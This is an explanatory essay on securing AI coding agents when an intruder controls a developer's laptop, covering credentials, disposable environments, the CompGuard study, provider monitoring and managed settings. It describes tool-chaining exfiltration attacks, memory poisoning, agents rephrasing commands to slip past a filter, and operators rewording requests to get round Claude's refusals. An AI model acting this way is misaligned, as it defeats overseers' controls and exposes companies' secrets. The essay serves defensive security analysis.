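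An agent that uses the developer's login, by contrast, has no added reach, but the logs don't show which of the two acted, and cancelling the agent's access also cancels the developer's. The better design gives the agent its own identity and has it act on behalf of a named developer. Each system then checks the permissions of both and refuses the request if either lacks the right. The log records, for instance, that the ticket agent opened a project for a particular person.

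Standards bodies are still working out how to decide what an agent may reach. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent should receive authority from a user and how to bind its identity to a person's. They also ask how to establish *least privilege*, the rule that a program should have only the access its work requires, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Finally, they ask whether a user is entitled to see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. A developer could have the right to read each ticket in a tracker and still not be someone who should receive a summary of every security weakness in it.

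Booth and colleagues name existing standards that might serve, including OAuth, which MCP already uses to authorise connections, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. Their paper was a draft, open for public comment until 2 April 2026. The project, run by NIST's NCCoE, plans to produce a practice guide with worked implementations. In November its page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as soliciting comments, and offered a summary of the comments received and an online hub of resources. A separate proposal on how agents should identify themselves is also unfinished. A note in OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise*, describes it as an individual's working draft and not a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules.

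A company can fix a shared ticket token without waiting for these standards. Ticket trackers and code hosts commonly let each developer authorise their own connection, which is then limited to that developer's rights. The standards matter more for agents that use several systems in one job or pass work to other agents, because each system then has to identify whom the previous one acted for.

### The reach the developer has anyway

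Removing the agent's added reach still leaves an intruder with the developer's 40 repositories and 3 ticket projects. Restricting the agent further won't protect these, because the intruder can open them all by hand. The company has to reduce what the developer's account and laptop can reach, and the coding agent is only one reason to do so.

Unused access is the easiest to remove. If the developer in the example changed code in 6 repositories last quarter, the company could keep write access to those 6 and make the other 34 read-only until the developer asks for more. An intruder who takes the laptop could still copy all 40, but could plant code in only 6. The company might also remove read access to repositories that hold something particularly valuable.

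**Fewer stored credentials.** Developers' machines collect passwords and keys over the years, many of them for finished projects. OWASP advises keeping secrets out of project files, where an agent may read them and send them to its provider, and suggests environment variables, vault services or encrypted stores instead. Environment variables, which are values that a running program can look up, give weaker protection against an intruder because any program under the developer's account can usually read them. The tampered Claude Code extension in October 2026 collected the names of these variables. A vault that releases one credential at a time, after the developer touches a security key, leaves much less for an intruder to find.

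OWASP and the joint guidance also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends. For high-impact actions, the joint guidance adds *just-in-time* credentials, which a system issues only when someone needs them. Expiry helps most after the company has removed the intruder. Suppose an intruder copies ten credentials on Monday and the security team cleans the laptop on Thursday. If the credentials last a year, the team has to find and cancel all ten, and missing one leaves a way back in. If they last an hour, all ten have expired by Thursday, though the intruder may have used them to create longer-lived access.

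Expiry gives much less protection in the first hour. The attackers in Elastic's infostealer cases typically logged in within minutes, well before a one-hour token would expire. An intruder who stays on the laptop can also request a new credential each time the old one expires, just as the developer's programs do. Requiring a touch of the security key for each new credential would make this harder, though developers will dislike doing it many times a day.

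A developer can work in a disposable environment, a temporary machine on a server that starts with one project and the credentials that project needs, and is deleted when the work is done. The laptop then does little more than display the work. An intruder who controls the laptop can still get into any open environment, and can perhaps start others, but won't find years of old keys there, and any program they leave in an environment is deleted with it.

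Giving each task a new isolated environment does not stop unwanted code from leaving with the finished work. NVIDIA's test of Codex used this setup, but the proposed code change still contained the unwanted delay. Each new environment also receives the repository's instruction files and hooks, including any that an intruder has altered in the shared copy.

**Approval for changes to production.** No account should be able to change customer-facing systems on its own. The code host or release system can block each change until a second person approves it. The agencies recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and say the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need it. As with permission prompts, the person who requested an action must not be able to approve it, and this applies equally to changes a developer makes without an agent.

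### A test of disposable environments

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, tested a defence that gives each action of an agent its own short-lived process and permissions. They were concerned that an agent can do harm by combining harmless tools. For example, one tool might check configuration files and have no network access, while another posts messages to the team and may not read files that hold credentials. If the first tool writes a password into its report and the agent uses the second to post that report, the password leaves the company without either tool breaking a rule. Five scanners that examine tools one at a time found nothing wrong with any of the 32 tools in the study.

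The CompGuard defence requires each tool to declare in advance which files, network addresses and environment variables it needs. When the agent calls a tool, a supervising program starts a fresh process with only those permissions, which the operating system's kernel enforces. When the tool finishes, the supervisor destroys the process and withdraws its permissions, so the next tool inherits neither. The project's files have to persist between actions for the agent to get any work done. CompGuard therefore tracks which data came from confidential sources, so that it can stop a tool from sending out a report that contains a password.

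The researchers built 360 attack tasks, and 354 ran to completion. They counted an attack as successful if the harmful result actually occurred, for instance if a marked secret reached a server they had set up.

| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded without CompGuard | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4% | 0.6% |
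| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.5% | 0.0% |

Newer models did worse without protection, apparently because they are better at carrying out multi-step plans. The few successful attacks against CompGuard achieved little. In one, 18 bytes of a marked secret reached a listening program on the same machine just before CompGuard killed the process, and nothing got further.

Shah and Kathrotia also tried a weaker version that only inspected the text of commands, much as a local allow-list does. It cut the attack success rate from 79.6% to 66.9% across their 280 core tasks. For one kind of attack the rate rose, from 17 of 30 tasks to 19 of 30, but a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. When the filter refused a command, the model often rewrote it in a form the filter did not recognise, so a list of forbidden words is a poor barrier to a program that can rephrase its commands.

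One reason for caution about CompGuard is that the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence. An attacker who studied it might find a weakness that a fixed set of tasks missed. The researchers also used only one family of models. CompGuard runs on Linux, and it would have to use different parts of the operating system on the Macs and Windows laptops that many developers use.

CompGuard does not protect against an intruder at the developer's keyboard, and it was not designed to. Its designers list the developer at the workstation as trusted. Before data leaves, CompGuard checks whether the user's original request asked for a report to be sent outside, but the intruder would be writing that request. It also asks for human approval before an agent changes the automatic release steps or other places where an attacker could leave code to run later, but the developer gives that approval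 at a terminal on the same machine, where the intruder could give it instead.

Much of the design would still work on a company server if a second person handled approvals, though nobody has tested that arrangement. The intruder could then use only the declared tools, each with its own narrow permissions, and CompGuard would still block the sending of data it had marked as confidential.

### What the restrictions cost developers

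These limits sometimes interrupt developers. Shah and Kathrotia gave agents 100 ordinary development tasks, and CompGuard wrongly blocked something in two of them. It raised no false alarms in 615 tool calls across another 100 cases, in which agents diagnosed faults in cloud software. In the development tasks, agents solved 98 with CompGuard and 91 without it. The unprotected agents ran out of allowed steps in nine tasks, and the researchers believe early refusals kept the protected agents from straying from the task.

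If a control wrongly blocks 2% of sessions, a company with 1,000 developers who each run 20 sessions a day would see about 400 wrongly blocked sessions daily, or one for each developer every two and a half days. Some developers would put up with that, but others would look for a way to turn the control off.

ZTAC disrupted developers' work much more. It added only four thousandths of a second to each request, but *Names Are Not Objects* reports that 3 of 7 developer workflows no longer worked. They needed to start new processes, set up a separate environment for a Python project, or use a common shortcut for recording changes in version control. Seven is a small sample, though many developers do these things every day. The results for the two defences aren't comparable, because each was tested on tasks its own designer chose. A company considering either would learn more by testing it on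 its own developers' work from the past week and counting how much still runs.

Approvals also take a lot of staff time if a company asks for many. If each of the 1,000 developers needs a colleague's approval twice a day, and each approval takes five minutes, the total is 167 hours a day, the full working day of about 21 people. If only changes to production need approval, and there are 60 of those a day, the total is five hours.

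Many developers give agents broad access. Salmon (2026), in *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks*, reports that the security company UpGuard examined more than 18,000 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories and found that about one developer in five had allowed high-risk actions without human oversight. UpGuard sells security products, and published files may differ from those developers use at work, but OWASP also says that many developers run agents with automatic approval.

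There is a serious case for broad access. A fault in one program often originates in another team's code, which an agent confined to one repository can't search. The developer then has to search by hand, which is the work the company bought the agent to save. Needs are also hard to predict, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, so a tight limit will often be wrong. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC accepts that agents could bring significant productivity gains.

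The official advice is nevertheless cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practice matures. CISA (2026), announcing the guidance, repeated that agents should not have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In May the NCSC advised giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Writing the software a company sells is hard to count as a low-risk task. Taken literally, the advice would keep coding agents out of the repositories where developers most want them, and I doubt that many companies already using them will go that far.

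Calculating added reach can help resolve part of this disagreement. When the agent can reach only what the developer can, confining it more tightly slows the developer but barely hinders an intruder at the keyboard, who can do the same work by hand. Tight confinement still protects against planted instructions, where the attacker has no access except through the agent, so a company should weigh the developers' lost time against that threat. Removing added reach hinders developers very little by comparison. In the example, the developer's agent loses access to 57 ticket projects that the developer could never open anyway, and the cloud agent stops accepting jobs on 160 repositories that belong to other teams.

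Some people need wider access, such as a platform team that updates the same library in all 200 repositories. The organisation can grant it in their own names for the week of the update and have a second person approve the changes. For the rest of the year, an intruder who takes over one of their laptops would get an agent with no more access than the laptop's owner has.

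## What can the makers of coding agents do?

The makers of coding agents can train their models to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for abuse, issue credentials that are less useful to a thief, and protect the agent's standing instructions. Refusals and monitoring depend on telling an intruder's requests from a developer's, which is hard for makers to do. Better credentials and protected instructions depend on this much less, so makers can probably achieve more with them.

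### What a provider sees

Anthropic and OpenAI each make a coding agent and run the model behind it. They know which account or key sent each request and which network address it came from. They also receive the whole conversation, which may include the contents of a password file that the agent opened. By default, a customer's own exported log contains much less.

The provider can't tell who is typing, because an intruder on a developer's laptop uses the developer's sign-in from the developer's usual network address. It also can't tell whether the work is authorised. A request at three in the morning to copy a customer database could be theft or a planned move to a new server. The developer's employer could find out by checking its schedule, or by noticing that the developer is on holiday.

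A thief who copies a credential and uses it elsewhere is easier to notice, because the address and the kind of work usually change. Some attackers try to hide this. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a French-speaking hacktivist who collected exposed keys from public software packages and spread requests across many of them so that the traffic would blend in with the owners' own. Anthropic lists the benefits of a stolen credential as resale value, free computing and "cover", since the activity appears to be the owner's.

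### Refusals

A model has little reason to refuse a request that looks like ordinary administration. In Darktrace's test, the agent did not refuse any of its nine jobs.

When a model refuses, the user can reword the request. In a propaganda case from Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude pointed out that a scheme for scoring radio staff took their politics into account, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. An intruder looking for credentials could reword a request just as easily.

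Models with stricter safeguards may be better at resisting this misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models; all the cyber operations in the report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks, but price and limited access could also explain some of the difference. Safeguards strict enough to stop an intruder would also obstruct administrators and security testers, who do much of the same work.

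Makers could have their agents refuse a few actions that developers almost never need, which would cause developers little inconvenience. One candidate is extracting every saved password from a computer's password store, as the attacker in Elastic's Mac case did through the ChatGPT application. An intruder could still type the command, but could no longer disguise it as the activity of an approved program.

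### Monitoring and closing accounts

Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The bans it describes were on accounts linked to the attackers. Closing an attacker's own account does not harm victims, so the provider can act on fairly modest evidence.

However, much of the cyber activity did not run on the attackers' own accounts. In at least three of the operations, attackers used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

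Faster detection would have shortened these campaigns. Cancelling the ShinyHunters key after one day would have cut the attackers' time with it by about 95%. But in another intrusion in the report, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a one-day response would have been too slow to prevent it. The report gives no figures for how quickly Anthropic usually notices misuse, and its cases can't supply an average because it describes them as the most notable, not the most typical.

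Closing a developer's account is a harder decision. If the provider is wrong, the developer can't work. If the company's own products use the same key, its customers lose service too. The provider will want stronger evidence first, and an intruder gains time while the provider looks for it.

A better first step would be to suspend only the suspicious session and alert the customer's administrator, who can phone the developer. The administrator also needs to know that the developer's machine may be compromised. Anthropic found criminals who posed as sellers of discounted AI access and gave their customers malware that stole logins. When a victim reset a key, the malware collected the new one.

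The report describes no cyber operation in which an intruder gave tasks to an agent on a victim's laptop. Such intrusions may be rare, or they may be hard for the provider to recognise.

Customers can do some of this monitoring themselves if the provider shares its records. Anthropic lets customers retrieve Claude Code transcripts, within the limits described earlier. OpenAI's equivalent service did not cover Codex on a user's own computer as of May 2026, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, by the security firm PromptArmor. A company could have Codex export a log, but PromptArmor warned that the company would set this up through defaults that users can change during a session. An intruder could change them too. PromptArmor's workaround was a hook in the settings that only administrators control.

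### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

A stolen API key works until someone cancels it. Providers now offer *workload identity federation*, in which a program proves its identity with a token from the company's own sign-in system and receives a short-lived token from the provider, so the company has no permanent key to steal. According to *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), Anthropic made this generally available on 17 June 2026 and records each request against a named service account. If every job has its own service account, the company can shut off one job without stopping the rest.

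The table compares Anthropic's *WIF reference*, as of 10 November 2026, with OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, as of 26 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Use with the company's coding agent | Claude Code is covered | Codex is in beta, on request |
| Narrowing what a token can do | Model requests only, or everything a standard key can do outside administration | An administrator can limit the permissions of API tokens |
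| Lifetime | One minute to 24 hours, with one hour as the default | Short, and the program must prove its identity again to renew |
| If an old API key is still on the machine | The old key takes precedence | For Codex, the new method takes precedence |
| Tie to a particular machine | The token works for whoever holds it | Optional certificate, for the API but not for Codex |

In Darktrace's test, a standard API key could reach the storage that carried the orders and OAuth sign-in credentials could not, but that doesn't make every OAuth token safe. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, as of June 2026, a federated token has the same access as a standard key by default, so a company that adopts federation and keeps the default would probably leave the storage exposed. Anthropic says the narrower setting blocks both file uploads and the agent service it built the storage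 for.

Anthropic doesn't offer finer permissions, such as read-only access to stored files, so a company whose jobs need to read those files must also let them write files.

The token lifetime setting matters too. A three-hour attack would need at least three tokens at the one-hour default, but only one at the 24-hour maximum.

Tying a credential to a machine would help more against copying. OpenAI's certificate option requires a program to present an accepted certificate along with its token, and the certificate works only with a matching private key. A thief who has only the token can't use it. If a security chip holds the private key and never releases it, the thief can't copy the key either. OpenAI doesn't offer the option for Codex, so it doesn't protect the agents on developers' laptops.

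Makers can also influence where a laptop stores the agent's sign-in. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of May 2026, Codex could keep it in a file or in the operating system's key store. The key store is usually safer, because it leaves no readable file for a thief to copy.

Anthropic lets API keys keep working alongside federation during the change, but warns that a program with a leftover key will silently use that key instead. A company could therefore believe it had finished the move while its programs were still using a permanent key. A personal post on the developer site DEV, *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*, notes that a company can disable API keys for a whole Anthropic workspace, which would reveal any program that still depends on one.

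None of this stops an intruder who stays on the laptop and uses the agent there.

### Protecting standing instructions

Coding agents ask users whether they trust a project before applying some of its settings. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, as of April 2026, says Codex loads a project's settings only after the user trusts it. Anthropic's documentation from July describes a similar step for rules that let Claude Code act without asking, when those rules are in a shared repository. Rules in the developer's own local file take effect without this step.

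This protects someone who downloads a stranger's code, but after a break-in it has the same weakness as a permission prompt. If the intruder alters a repository that colleagues already trust, they may have no reason to reconsider that trust.

**Saved memory.** Cisco researchers found a way to alter Claude Code's memory so that the agent gave its user insecure guidance in every project, even after a restart. Anthropic changed the product in response. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler argues that companies should manage an agent's memory as strictly as secrets, by recording where each entry came from, giving it an expiry date and requiring explicit authorisation.

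Only making memory entries expire would work reliably against an intruder who is using the agent as the developer. If the intruder asks the agent to remember something, the developer will be recorded as the source, and the intruder can authorise the entry. Expiry after 30 days would at least remove it, although developers would have to renew their useful entries.

A maker could have its agent load instructions only if they carry a valid digital signature, which becomes invalid when anyone changes the text. The signer has to keep the signing key off the developer's laptop, or the intruder can sign the altered version. The colleague who approves changes could also sign them. This would suit a team's shared instructions better than a developer's own notes, which change too often to sign each time.

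A maker could also have the agent show what has changed in its instructions since the last session. A colleague who fetches an altered repository would then see the new lines before the agent acts on them. On the compromised laptop, the intruder could open a session first and dismiss the warning, so the agent should also report the change to the company.

Both companies document settings that only an administrator can change. As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes how a company can stop Claude Code from running without permission prompts, make it ignore the developer's own permission rules and limit which connected tools it can load. If one of the main restrictions has an invalid value, Claude Code applies the strictest interpretation.

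Anthropic acknowledges that someone can get around settings stored on the machine by using administrator rights or other programs. Settings delivered from Anthropic's servers are harder to alter, because the next successful update overwrites any change to the local copy. However, some new settings sent this way, such as hooks, take effect only after the developer accepts them in an open session, so an intruder at the keyboard could presumably delay them by not accepting.

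OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June 2026, distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which users can change, though only until Codex next starts. Only the requirements are useful against an intruder. They can cover approvals, the sandbox, hooks and connected tools. In its May documentation, OpenAI said Codex checks both the name and the identity of a connected tool against the company's list, so an intruder can't get a different tool accepted by giving it an approved name.

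### Who should carry the duty when there is no flaw?

Researchers routinely report flaws to software companies, which fix them before the researchers publish. According to MintMCP, the trust question in Claude Code once had a flaw that let a malicious repository run commands before the user could read the question, and Anthropic fixed it before the security company Check Point published its findings on 25 February 2026.

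The usual process for disclosing vulnerabilities doesn't fit an intruder who uses an agent as its maker intended. Darktrace told Anthropic about its test before publication only as a courtesy. Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette told Help Net Security that there was no vulnerability to disclose, and described the design choices involved as "trade-offs between capability and exposure".

Providers have good reasons to put the duty on customers. The intrusion starts on a machine the customer manages, and the customer decides who has administrator rights and which systems the agent can reach. Anthropic stresses in its threat report that the attackers stole the keys from customers' environments and did not compromise Anthropic's systems. It adds in its documentation that federation is only as strong as the customer's sign-in system. OpenAI similarly judged that NVIDIA's attack on Codex added no significant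 risk beyond that of a compromised library. Restricting every agent would also slow down developers whose laptops are secure.

Customers can't choose narrower permissions than the provider offers, or inspect storage that the provider doesn't show them. Providers set the defaults, and a firm with five developers and no security staff will probably keep them. The provider also bills the customer for a thief's use of the model, which weakens its incentive to catch the thief quickly unless it refunds the charges.

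It makes sense to give each task to whoever can do it with the least work. Suppose 10,000 companies use tokens that have broad access by default, and each needs two hours to find and test the narrower setting. That is 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year, and many companies would never do it. If the provider made the narrow setting the default and one company in ten needed broad access, 1,000 companies would spend 2,000 hours changing it. Some of their programs would break until they switched, so the provider would have to give notice. These figures are invented, but the narrow default would take less work overall unless most customers needed broad access.

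Customers should secure their laptops, remove leftover keys and limit administrator rights, since no provider can do that for them. Providers and customers both have to deal with suspicious sessions, because the provider may be the first to see a strange request, but only the customer can find out whether the developer made it.

A maker may also be the only party that knows whom an incident has affected. After the tampered Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace, Cursor planned to contact the affected users directly, according to Help Net Security. Makers could reasonably be expected to give customers the same warning when a developer's agent starts behaving as if an intruder were using it, even if nobody has found a flaw. Companies that buy agents from Google, Microsoft or Cursor can ask for that commitment in the contract, along with access to the session records they would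 need to investigate.
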